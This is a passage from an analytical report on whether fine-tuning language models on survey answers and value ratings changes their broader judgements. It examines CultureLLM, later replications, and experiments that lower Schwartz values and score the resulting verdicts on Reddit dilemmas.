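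Nie and colleagues found a real case of a good held-out score without transfer. They trained models to give low ratings to statements about conformity, and the ratings also fell on held-out statements, but none of the three models shifted its judgements of everyday conflicts in the intended direction. For several other values in the same experiment, the ratings fell and the judgements did shift, so nobody could have predicted from the drop in ratings alone which values would transfer.

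This argument doesn't rule out transfer. All training leaves a model's behaviour on other text open in this way, yet instruction tuning on a limited set of sample replies makes models more helpful with many other kinds of request. But developers know this because they and their users have tried those requests, not because anyone worked it out from the training loss.

### Predicting an answer and endorsing it

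Better survey prediction may also show only that a model has learned facts about the people surveyed. A pollster can know that 29% of Andorrans are somewhat interested in politics without becoming more interested herself, and she can know how Andorrans answer a question about divorce without changing her own mind about it. The prompt used by Cao and colleagues asks how someone from Andorra would answer, so a model can reach a low loss through knowledge of Andorrans alone. The prompt ends in the first person, with "my answer would be (", but the target is the distribution of answers across four options, which isn't an opinion that any single respondent holds.

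Other teams train on something closer to endorsement. Li and colleagues insert the instruction "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well" before the questions with Arabic answers, and train the model to give one answer in that role. Nie and colleagues name no population. One of their templates asks the model to rate how much a statement "motivates your actions", and the training data supply the rating. Such training seems more likely to affect how a model behaves when it speaks for itself, so a positive result from Nie and colleagues is weak evidence about models trained to predict Andorrans' survey answers. However, a self-rating is still a single digit after a fixed kind of prompt, and a model can learn to write "1" after statements about conformity without changing in any other way.

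Training on many countries at once adds another difficulty, because their answers conflict. A model can predict conflicting answers, but they can't all be its own view. In an example from Li and colleagues' data, the answer to whether men make better political leaders than women is "disagree" for the English-language culture and "strongly agree" for the Arabic one.

To see what the loss rewards here, take two invented countries, one where 80% of people agree with a statement and one where 20% do. A model that ignores the country's name does best by predicting 50% for both, which costs it

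$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19\text{ nats}$$

per country. A model that uses the name can bring the loss down to zero. Training on many countries therefore rewards a model for tying each set of answers to a name. Whatever spreads to its general behaviour is more likely to be what the countries share, or something like their average.

This matters for the woman in Lagos because Cao and colleagues did not train on Nigerian answers. Even if the training did change the model's advice, there would be little reason to expect it to move towards what Nigerians think. Li and colleagues train one model for nine cultures together and also a separate model for each, which avoids the conflict. With separate models, though, somebody has to decide which one a given user gets.

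### Shared weights and partial transfer

Supporters of the transfer view can reply that both models in the thought experiment are unrealistic, because a neural network doesn't store its survey rule separately. The adapter stays active outside surveys, and the network reuses the same internal features for many purposes, so an update that changes survey answers will usually change other outputs to some extent. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that training a model on one value also changed others, although they trained on whole replies instead of survey answers.

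The reply is right that some spread to other behaviour is likely, but how much is a separate question, which a toy model can help clarify. The model was made up for this report and doesn't come from any study. Its two adjustable numbers are $w$, which represents a general disposition, and $u$, which represents a correction that applies only to survey-like text. A fixed number $s$ represents how strongly such text activates the correction. Survey answers depend on $w+s\cdot u$, and all other behaviour depends on $w$ alone.

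Both numbers start at zero, and training drives the survey output $w+su$ to 2 by reducing the loss $\tfrac12(w+su-2)^2$. The slopes of this loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=w+su-2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=s\,(w+su-2).$$

In gradient descent each number moves in proportion to its own slope, so at every step $u$ moves $s$ times as far as $w$. Because both started at zero, $u=sw$ throughout. When the survey output reaches 2, we have $w+s^2w=2$, and therefore

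$$w=\frac{2}{1+s^2}.$$

| Strength of the survey cue, $s$ | Behaviour elsewhere, $w$ | Survey-only correction, $u$ | Survey output, $w+su$ | Share of the change that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 10% |

Half of the change carries over to other behaviour when $s=1$ and only a tenth when $s=3$, so transfer is a matter of degree, as the reply suggests. But the survey output is 2 in every row, and it would also be 2 on a held-out survey question, because that question triggers the same correction. A developer therefore can't tell from the survey score which row describes their model.

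The choice of training data can also change the amount of transfer without changing the survey score. Suppose the developer mixes in ordinary conversations that keep $w$ at zero. Training then ends with $w=0$ and $u=2/s$ (as long as $s$ isn't zero), so the survey output is again 2, but nothing transfers.

Nobody has measured a quantity like $s$ for the models in these studies. A rigid template plausibly makes it large, because the model can easily recognise the survey format. Cao and colleagues used one fixed template. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each question in several ways, and Nie and colleagues used a set of paraphrased templates. Both kinds of variation might weaken the cue somewhat, but the answers were still short and fixed, so the format remained easy to tell apart from a conversation.

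The toy example also assumes that the shared number $w$ is a value. Survey training also rewards reading the options, keeping to the requested format and not putting all the probability on one answer, and any of these could carry over to other tasks instead. Adilazuarda and colleagues saw fewer invalid responses on other tasks after WVS training, and conclude that the training improved the models' ability to follow instructions but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values. A better score on another task is therefore not yet evidence that values have transferred.

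### How the training could do damage

Both sides of this argument can support the damage view. If a model became less accurate about facts, or more willing to help with something harmful, the survey loss wouldn't show it, because neither change affects the option probabilities after a survey prompt. And if shared weights spread the effects of training, those effects may not be good. Researchers who hold the damage view have described several kinds of damage but disagree about the mechanism.

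One kind occurs within the survey answers themselves. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei calls it "consensus collapse", where training pushes a model's answers "toward one stereotype per group". A model that must give one answer for each person is right most often when it gives the most common one, so a developer who selects for accuracy also selects against minority opinions. In Ziaei's experiments, the most accurate fine-tuned model kept 11% of the spread in Nigerian answers. How strong this effect is should depend on the training objective. Cao and colleagues' loss, for instance, penalises a model that puts all its probability on one option. A chatbot would show the same flattening only if the effect carried over from survey answers to conversation.

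Adilazuarda and colleagues worry that relying on survey data alone "can homogenize cultural norms and interfere with factual knowledge". Such damage can occur without any transfer of values if training changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. Li and colleagues and Nie and colleagues report more reassuring results, with no serious loss on tests of general ability.

The transfer view can also lead to a more worrying conclusion. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 2 7B to match different profiles of the ten Schwartz values (basic human values such as security, achievement and power, as defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz). They found these models more prone to harmful output than the untuned one. Their explanation, that such models "genuinely generate text according to the aligned values", presupposes that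 values transfer. A model that has learned to rate power as very important and then acts on that rating may well be more dangerous than one that only gives the rating.

The result from Choi, Lee and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Adilazuarda and colleagues, who attribute much of the change they saw to better instruction following. The two teams trained their models differently, which may explain the disagreement. Choi, Lee and colleagues first taught each model to write arguments that express its target values, then to rate value statements, so any change in its free text could come from training on the arguments. Training on values also doesn't always reduce safety. Arora and colleagues found that training on replies that express positive values made models safer, so the effect on safety probably depends on which values and what kind of text a developer chooses.

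### Where the views part

All three views are compatible with every survey score reported so far. They differ on what connects a model's survey answers to the rest of its behaviour. On the transfer view, the connection is a set of values that the training changes. Adilazuarda and colleagues doubt that the training changes values at all, and suspect that much of the improvement is in the model's ability to follow instructions. On the agnostic view, nobody can say what the connection is or how strong it is without measuring it for the particular model and training method.

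The three views also differ on what would count as evidence. Li and colleagues treat higher scores on tasks such as detecting offensive language as a sign that the model has learned cultural differences. Someone who holds the agnostic view would also want to know whether a model trained on another country's answers improves just as much. Someone who holds the damage view would want that comparison and a check for losses in knowledge, safety and the variety of opinion within each group.

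Even if everyone accepted that values do transfer, they could still disagree about whether that is desirable. Li and colleagues want a model to absorb a culture's answers because this makes it more useful to people from that culture. Choi, Lee and colleagues see absorbing people's values as a source of risk, since some of those values go together with harmful behaviour. More experiments can show how much of a population's outlook a model takes on, but not whether it should.

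Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on Nigerian answers and another on German answers, and the woman in Lagos sends both her question about the job abroad. On the transfer view, the Nigerian copy should give her parents' wishes more weight than the German copy. If the training mainly improves instruction following, both copies should change in much the same way. If Choi, Lee and colleagues are right, the Nigerian copy might also defer to family authority even when that would hurt her, for instance if her parents were forcing her into a marriage. Those who hold the agnostic view would make no prediction and would ask to read the replies.

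## Whether gains on cultural tasks come from the values in the survey

CultureLLM is the main reason to think that survey training might help outside surveys. Li and colleagues released it in February 2024. They trained models on answers to the World Values Survey, and the models got better at tasks such as detecting offensive posts. Later work suggests that the values in those answers explain little of the improvement. Models trained this way also learn to answer in the requested format, and a model trained on one country's answers often does better on another country's texts than the model trained on that other country's answers.

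### Fifty questions and five hundred paraphrases

Li and colleagues chose 50 of the WVS's 294 questions, on topics from family duties to immigration and fair elections. They rewrote each one so that the model answers with a number, for example from 1 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". They treated the average answer in a culture as the correct one. They averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq for the Arabic model, and from Mexico and Argentina for the Spanish one. Averaging discards the disagreement within a culture. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) studies this loss in other models trained on the WVS.

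Fifty examples are few for fine-tuning, so the researchers used GPT-4 to generate more. GPT-4 first rewrote each question in several ways. The researchers then converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept a rewrite only if its similarity to the original was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Next, software marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each rewrite, and GPT-4 supplied synonyms for them. With five rewrites per question and two sentences from each, this produced 500 new questions, all with the original answers. The filter isn't perfect, since one published paraphrase changes a survey statement about making one's parents proud to one about bringing them "vanity". Still, 50 human readers rated a sample of the paraphrases 4.60 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

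The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result through OpenAI's service for $6 per model. They made one model for each of nine cultures, which they defined by language, and a joint model for all nine. They tested the models on 59 classification datasets, with 68,607 texts in all, and one set of 65 open-ended questions. On the average classification score, the separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%, which put them about level with GPT-4. The joint model beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%. All of these are old models now. The gain from separate training was much smaller on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, whose score rose from 39.1 to 40.9.

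### Why this looked like transfer

In most of the tests, the model has to label a post or comment, for example as offensive, hateful, threatening or spam. For offensive language, it has to answer "OFF" if the sentence is offensive and "NOT_OFF" if it isn't. The training data contained only survey questions in English, while most of the test texts are social media posts in other languages, so a higher score on these tests counts as transfer. Values could plausibly affect the labels, because whether people find a joke about women offensive depends partly on what they think about women, and several of the 50 survey questions are about that.

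It is hard to see how the values in the survey would help with other tests, such as identifying spam in Turkish emails or Chinese text messages. Li and colleagues suggest that attitudes to privacy might matter here, and they offer similar explanations for the other tasks, but they don't measure any of these links. One of the "Korean" datasets consists of English posts from Reddit, so a model's score on it is weak evidence about Korean values.

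The open-ended questions come closest to what the woman in Lagos wants from a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote them on the survey's topics, and Gemini Pro judged whether CultureLLM's or GPT-3.5's answers better fitted each culture. CultureLLM scored higher for every culture except Turkish. Its widest lead was for Korean, the one culture where classification showed no clear improvement, so the two kinds of test don't seem to measure the same thing. GPT-3.5 tended to hedge where CultureLLM gave a plain opinion, and Gemini may have scored CultureLLM higher for that reason. Testing the German model on the Korean questions would have helped separate the effect of cultural fit from that of directness, but Li and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

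The results for each part of the method are also ambiguous. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Most of the gain appeared only when the training data also included paraphrases of those questions, which contain no new information about what anyone values. The repetition may have helped the model learn the survey answers, or the model may have just gotten more practice at giving short answers.

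### Fewer unusable answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues ran a harder test of CultureLLM's training data. They trained separate LoRA adapters for ten cultures (the original nine plus Greek) on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on the same 59 datasets, which contain 68,607 texts.

Their main score, like that of Li and colleagues, is F1. If TP is the number of offensive posts that the model labels correctly, FP the number of harmless posts that it wrongly calls offensive, and FN the number of offensive posts that it misses, then

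$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The score, which here runs from 0 to 100, is high only if the model finds most of the offensive posts without flagging many inoffensive ones.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after WVS training | Invalid answers before | Invalid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 | 20.12% | 14.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 | 21.20% | 10.82% |
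| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 | 11.75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 | 6.8% | 0% |

The paper gives two scores for the instruction-tuned Llama after training, 29.61 in one table and 27.98 in the table of results by culture. The ten cultures' scores average 27.98. Both figures are below the model's score of 30.00 before training. More than half of the drop from 30.00 to 27.98 comes from the Spanish texts, where the score fell from 39.14 to 25.85.

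An invalid answer is one that contains no usable label. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked whether a German post insulting the Social Democrats was offensive, and it started copying out the post instead. Such an answer counts as an error even if the model could have classified the post correctly. If a model judges 100 posts, half of them offensive, and gets 80% of each kind right, it has 40 hits, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, for an F1 of 80. If a fifth of its answers to each kind are unusable, it has 32 hits, 8 false alarms and 18 misses, and its F1 falls to about 71. A little training that fixes the format would therefore raise this model's score by about 9 points, even if its judgements stayed the same.

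This could well explain the base Llama's gain, especially since the survey data and the test prompts in this experiment mark the question and the answer with the same two headings. It doesn't explain why the three instruction-tuned models scored slightly lower after training, even though they gave far more usable answers. Those answers were probably less accurate than before.

A joint adapter, trained on all ten cultures at once, raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score to 34.57, well above both the untrained model and the separate adapters. Li and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-3.5. The survey template that Adilazuarda and colleagues print doesn't name a culture. If they used it for the joint adapter too, the model saw conflicting answers to the same questions with nothing to show which culture each answer came from, and it is hard to see how it could have learned any one culture's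 values. The joint adapter may have done better because it trained on ten times as much data.

Nobody has published GPT-3.5's share of invalid answers before and after CultureLLM's training, so it is unclear how much of the original 8.1% is due to format. But Li and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 sometimes said it couldn't judge a sentence without context, a reply that would also score as an error.

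### Whether the Korean adapter does best on Korean texts

If an adapter has learned Korean values and those values matter for judging Korean posts, it should do better on Korean posts than an adapter trained on Turkish answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on every culture's texts to check this. They summarise the results in a score called C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness. If $M_{i,j}$ is the F1 of the adapter for culture $i$ on texts from culture $j$, then for $n$ cultures

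$$\text{C-DIST}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}.$$

For each culture's texts, one divides the score of that culture's own adapter by the best score that any adapter achieved on them, and then averages over the cultures. Here are three invented cases with only two adapters:

| Case | Korean adapter on Korean / Turkish texts | Turkish adapter on Korean / Turkish texts | C-DIST |
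|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter is best on its own texts | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | (60/60 + 50/50) / 2 = 1.0 |
| Korean adapter is best on both | 60 / 55 | 48 / 44 | (60/60 + 44/55) / 2 = 0.9 |
| The adapters don't differ | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | (50/50 + 50/50) / 2 = 1.0 |

As the last case shows, a C-DIST of 1 can mean either that each adapter has specialised in its own culture or that all of them do equally well everywhere. A low score is easier to interpret, because it means another culture's adapter often did clearly better.

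The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76. In the appendix's table for this model, only two of the ten adapters, Chinese and Spanish, were the best on their own culture's texts. The Spanish adapter was best on eight of the ten sets, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter got only 42% of the Spanish adapter's score. The Spanish adapter was trained on the opinions of Mexicans and Argentines, which seem unlikely to be the best guide to what offends people in Iraq. The paper's prose describes the reverse pattern, with every adapter improving on Spanish texts, but the table isn't labelled that way.

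The same table can be used to compare adapters from matching and non-matching cultures, which C-DIST does not do. An adapter from the matching culture reached 0.76 of the best score on average, and an adapter from one of the other nine cultures reached 0.72. So for this model, having the right culture's answers helped only a little.

### Knowledge after survey training

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested the adapted models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry, where cultural values should not affect the answers. The base Llama's average fell from 35.05 to 33.57, and the instruction-tuned Llama's fell from 45.38 to 42.78. The instruction-tuned model improved according to the paper's text, but its table shows this drop. The paper doesn't report Gemma's and Qwen's scores before adaptation, so we can't tell whether theirs fell too.

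The scores behind the averages vary widely. With the base Llama, the Bengali adapter scored 48.67 and the Turkish one 19.74, although both trained on the same questions and differed only in the answers. Survey answers about family and immigration can't have added to the model's knowledge of biology and are unlikely to have erased it. More likely, the training changed how the model chooses among options, for instance by making it favour one of them.

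Another result in the paper supports this. After the instruction-tuned Llama was trained only on stories about social norms, 72.3% of its MMLU answers were invalid and its score dropped to 19.63. When it was trained on the stories and the survey questions together, it gave no invalid answers and scored 50.43. The model trained only on stories evidently kept most of its knowledge but stopped giving answers in a usable form. In the combined training, the survey questions seem to have given the model practice answering multiple-choice questions.

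Li and colleagues found no such losses in Llama 2 70B. After CultureLLM training, its score on a set of school math problems stayed at 56.8, and its average on reasoning tasks rose from 51.2 to 53.3, although the English model's average fell to 48.8. Training on cultural data that doesn't come from surveys can also reduce accuracy. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) fine-tuned a finished model on such data, and the changes in the model's accuracy on five benchmarks ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.0.

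### Adding stories about everyday situations

The stories come from NormAd, a dataset about manners and social norms in many countries. In a British example, Elena texts her friend Tom before she visits and asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time. The question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. Each story comes with background on the country and an explanation. Adilazuarda and colleagues thought that such stories would give a model an idea of how people act on their values, which a bare survey answer does not.

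| Instruction-tuned model | F1, untrained | F1, WVS | F1, WVS and NormAd | C-DIST, WVS | C-DIST, WVS and NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.00 | 29.61 | 40.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.43 | 39.22 | 40.01 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.13 | 48.05 | 47.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

(The figures after training come from the paper's comparison of data sources, which is why Llama's 29.61 and Qwen's 48.05 differ from the earlier table.)

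Llama improved a great deal, but Gemma and Qwen did no better with the stories than with no training. In the abstract of the conference version, Adilazuarda and colleagues say that the richer data improve classification. In another version, they say that the effects can vary, which fits these numbers better.

Even for Llama, most of the improvement wasn't specific to a culture. After training on the stories, the matching adapter reached 0.89 of the best score on average, up from 0.76, but adapters from other cultures also rose, from 0.72 to about 0.81. The matching adapter's advantage roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, but stayed small. It was the best adapter on its own texts in only one of the ten cases, Spanish. More story data might widen the gap, since some cultures had very little. The Korean adapter had 27 stories, while the Arabic one had 239.

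### What CultureLLM's supporters can reply

The results from Adilazuarda and colleagues are limited evidence against CultureLLM because they didn't repeat the original experiment. They used different prompts and models that are probably much smaller than GPT-3.5. The tests may also be poor measures of learned values. If spotting spam has nothing to do with Turkish values, a model that has learned those values perfectly will do no better on Turkish spam than any other model. The matching adapter's lack of advantage would then be weak evidence about what the model learned, but CultureLLM's own gains on such tests couldn't be evidence of learned values either.

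Qwen's C-DIST after survey training alone was 0.92, higher than any that Llama reached. This isn't strong evidence of cultural specialisation, because adapters that hardly differ also score close to 1, and survey training moved Qwen's average F1 by less than a point. Llama's improvement when stories were added to its training is a better argument for supporters. It suggests that training on a culture's values might be sound and that fifty survey questions provide too little information about them, though the results for Gemma and Qwen count against this.

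The most favourable later result for CultureLLM comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*. They ran its method again on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose score had fallen for Adilazuarda and colleagues, with two classification tasks for each of five cultures. These are the F1 scores, with the bottom row worked out from the rows above it:

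| Texts | Untrained | Prompt only | CultureLLM, separate | CultureLLM, joint | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.97 | 56.34 | 49.73 | 56.64 | 57.18 |
| Bengali | 48.18 | 49.33 | 46.30 | 49.33 | 51.53 |
| Chinese | 29.96 | 27.63 | 31.78 | 36.44 | 49.57 |
| Spanish | 48.39 | 52.60 | 53.39 | 50.62 | 54.71 |
| Turkish | 44.14 | 57.42 | 58.52 | 57.88 | 61.69 |
| Average | 40.3 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 54.9 |

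Separate CultureLLM training helped on four of the five cultures and raised the average by more than 7 points. It isn't clear why the two teams got opposite results from the same model. They worded the test prompts differently, and ten tasks are a small part of the original 59.

However, a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, raised the average slightly more than the separate training did. The prompt contained instructions to consider the text with methods from anthropology, such as looking at a custom from inside and outside the group. This suggests that the model already had much of what it needed for these tasks. The joint model again did better on average than the separate ones, which would be surprising if the gain came from learning the right culture's values. Zhang and colleagues don't report invalid answers, so part of the gain in every column could come from better formatting.

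The benefit also varies in a larger model. CultureLLM training lowered Llama 3.3 70B's Arabic average from 65.11 to 62.76 but raised its Bengali average from 33.01 to 41.46.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on true-or-false questions about food, etiquette and other customs in five countries. Separate CultureLLM training raised the average score from about 42 to 53, and joint training raised it to 54. The 50 survey questions contain no facts about German food or Korean table manners, so the training must have changed how the model used knowledge it already had, or how readily it answered "true".

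### Training data written for the task

CultureManager, the last column in the table, is the method Zhang and colleagues propose instead. They argue that training data should look like the task, and that a survey question about how important family is in one's life is too far from judging a post. The developer supplies the task's name and some unlabelled examples. GPT-4o then writes web searches such as "Spanish cultural expressions of negative stance in social media", an automated search tool fetches and summarises pages, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled practice examples in the task's format. Each culture has its own LoRA adapter, trained on about 1,000 of these examples. When a new text arrives, the model first classifies it by culture, and software switches on the matching adapter. On most tasks, this classification is correct more than 95% of the time.

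CultureManager has the best average for four of the five cultures, and a model fine-tuned directly on the tasks did slightly better on the fifth, Spanish. But CultureManager's training examples use the same format and labels as the test, so the gain could come from practice at the task as well as from knowledge of the culture. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since direct fine-tuning on the tasks averaged only about 45 across the five cultures. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants a better Turkish spam filter, but it does matter for the woman in Lagos, because nobody can generate practice examples in advance for every question people bring to a chatbot.

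In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama first on WVS answers and then on the generated task examples. For four of the five cultures, this worked better than either kind of training alone, so the survey stage added something that the task examples didn't supply. It would be clearer whether that was the culture's values if they had also tried a different country's survey answers in the first stage.

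da Silva and colleagues have since built models that would suit such a comparison. They followed CultureLLM's recipe and gave each of their six models a German adapter and a Mexican one, with identical settings for both. They rebuilt the Mexican training data from scratch because CultureLLM's Spanish set mixes in Argentina. Apart from chance, any difference between the two adapters of a model has to come from the survey answers. So far they have compared the adapters only on other survey questions, and not on offensive posts or requests for advice.

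## Whether training on value ratings changes judgements and choices

The most direct test of transfer so far is by Nie and colleagues, in a paper first released in August 2025 and since revised and retitled. They trained copies of the same model on the same value statements, changed only the ratings, and tested the copies on something other than a survey. The work on CultureLLM lacks this kind of comparison. Models that had learned to give a value the lowest rating usually judged other people's quarrels a little more like someone who doesn't care about that value. How far they shifted depended on the model, the value and, to a surprising degree, the wording of the statements.

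### Value injection

The idea of training a model towards a chosen set of values is a few years older. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, called it value injection and wanted to use it to predict how people behave. They took a questionnaire about the ten Schwartz values, answered by 54,763 people in 28 European countries, and grouped similar respondents into 100 clusters. The average scores of each cluster and each country gave 128 value profiles, and they trained a separate version of LLaMA 7B for each profile. Each version learned to write arguments that a person with its profile would make, and to answer with ratings on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me".

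They then gave each version the value questionnaire and measured its error, where 0 is a perfect match with the profile. Versions trained on both ratings and arguments had an error of 0.034, and versions trained only on ratings had 0.053. Versions trained only on arguments had 0.182, hardly better than the 0.189 of an untrained LLaMA with the profile in its prompt. So learning to argue from a set of values barely changed the ratings. This lack of transfer in the opposite direction, from free text to a questionnaire, is some evidence against the idea that one shared set of values produces both.

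The fully trained versions also predicted what people with the same profile would do in everyday situations, with an error of 0.071. Their error in predicting those people's opinions on other survey questions was 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for models that only had the profile in the prompt. These results don't show how training on ratings alone affects a model's own judgements, because the models were predicting people's responses and their training mixed arguments with ratings.

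### Lowering one value at a time

Nie and colleagues used only ratings. They started with 594 statements written by a language model, each expressing one of the ten Schwartz values. One statement, for self-direction, is "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies." They used templates to turn the statements into about 16,000 prompts for a rating from 1 to 6.

The researchers first recorded how Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B rated the statements before fine-tuning. Then they picked a value, such as benevolence, and trained a LoRA adapter to rate every statement about that value 1 and give every other statement its original rating. They repeated this for all ten values. They also trained a control version on the model's original ratings, so that it was also trained on the format. This control matters because better formatting may explain part of CultureLLM's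 gains.

The adapters had rank 256, giving them 32 times as many trainable parameters per matrix as rank-8 adapters, so the results may not carry over to lighter training.

On held-out statements about the value that training aimed to lower, the average rating fell by 2.26 points for Falcon, 2.39 for Llama and 2.57 for Qwen, out of a possible 5. Ratings for the other nine values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average, so the change was fairly selective. The effect also varied by value. Benevolence ratings fell by 2.6 to 3.6 points depending on the model, while hedonism ratings fell by at most 0.6 points and didn't fall at all in Falcon.

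### Verdicts on Reddit dilemmas

The main test outside the survey uses posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. There are three possible verdicts: the writer was in the wrong, the writer was not in the wrong, or neutral. The researchers compute the probability the model gives each verdict, rather than having it write a reply, and scale the three probabilities to add up to one.

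GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at the centre of the conflict. It also predicted the verdicts of someone who cared a lot about that value and someone who cared little. Two paid annotators checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable, rating the choice of value 4.1 out of 5 on average and the verdicts 4.4.

The score is called Probability Gain:

$$PG=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(p_i^{\text{trained}}-p_i^{\text{baseline}}\bigr).$$

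The weight $w_i$ is +1 for the verdict of someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the verdict of someone who cares a lot, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. Suppose a woman posts that she took a job abroad although her parents had begged her to stay. Someone who prizes self-direction would say she was not in the wrong, and someone who doesn't would say she was. Here is what a gain of 18.5% could look like after training that lowers self-direction (the probabilities are invented):

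| Verdict | Weight | Before | After | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wrong | +1 | 25% | 34.25% | +9.25 |
| Neutral | +0.5 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Not in the wrong | −1 | 60% | 50.75% | +9.25 |
| Probability Gain | | | | 18.5 |

Each point of probability that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, as a loss for the first and a gain for the second. A gain of 18.5, out of a maximum of 200, therefore means that about 9 points moved. In this example, the model's most probable verdict is still that the woman did nothing wrong.

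These are the results for the seven values with enough posts to be informative:

| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Power | 243 | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Security | 500 | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
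| Universalism | 500 | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

For five of the seven values, training shifted verdicts in the intended direction in all three models. For power, it clearly did so only in Llama, and for conformity, in none of the models. Most of the average shifts were small in absolute terms, equivalent to moving 2.5 to 9 percentage points of probability to the opposite verdict.

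Qwen's average looks much better than the others mainly because of one value, security. Without it, the averages are 3.9 for Falcon, 10.2 for Llama and 9.5 for Qwen. It isn't clear why security is such an outlier in Qwen.

The half weight for the remaining verdict, which is usually the neutral one, is questionable because a model that became more noncommittal about everything, moving equally away from both opposing verdicts, would get a positive score without any change in its values. Nie and colleagues repeated the calculation with a weight of 0, which removes this effect. The averages across all ten values were then 6.13, 9.74 and 18.93, so noncommittal answers don't explain the overall result. They may explain Falcon's result for universalism, which dropped from 3.62 to 0.91.

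The training might instead have made the models more critical, or more lenient, towards everyone. If caring little about security usually leads to one verdict, a general drift towards that verdict would look like a change in how much the model values security. The control doesn't rule this out, because it wasn't trained to rate a whole category of statements 1. Running the security adapter on posts about benevolence and self-direction could test this, much as Adilazuarda and colleagues ran the Turkish adapter on Korean posts, but the per-value tables score each adapter only on posts about its own value.

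### Why conformity failed

Held-out ratings for conformity fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, about as much as those for other values, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was responsible. They found that 74.5% of the conformity statements contained terms such as "follow", "obey" or "respect", while only 20% contained terms such as "choose", "pursue" or "support". For most other values, the pattern was reversed.

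To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as things a person actively does. They also had it rewrite the statements for three values that had transferred well, in the opposite direction. The sentence about setting goals in education, for example, became one saying that clear personal goals are important. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the value and the general meaning the same. After training on the new statements, Probability Gain changed as follows:

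| Value | Rewrite | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | More active | −3.58 to 3.55 | −2.39 to 2.81 | −3.04 to 2.03 |
| Benevolence | Less active | 3.48 to −0.57 | 9.04 to 1.32 | 13.98 to 10.36 |
| Universalism | Less active | 3.62 to −0.22 | 8.17 to 2.16 | 14.55 to −11.76 |

Self-direction, the third value, also transferred less in every model after its rewrite.

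Nie and colleagues conclude that action wording gives a stronger signal for behaviour. This seems right, but the result fits poorly with the transfer view. If training had lowered a model's general regard for universalism, changing "I work for fairness" to "fairness matters to me" should make little difference, but in Qwen it reversed the effect. The training seems more likely to lower the model's support for particular kinds of action, which shifts its verdicts when a post involves similar actions. A defender of the transfer view could answer that the less active sentences express the value more weakly. This is possible, since GPT-4o was also told to make them more passive.

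This finding suggests that training on real surveys may also transfer poorly. Questionnaires such as the WVS often ask how important something is in a person's life, and "X is important to me" is one of the phrasings that Nie and colleagues told GPT-4o to use for the less active rewrites, which transferred poorly.

### Raising values, and other ways to train

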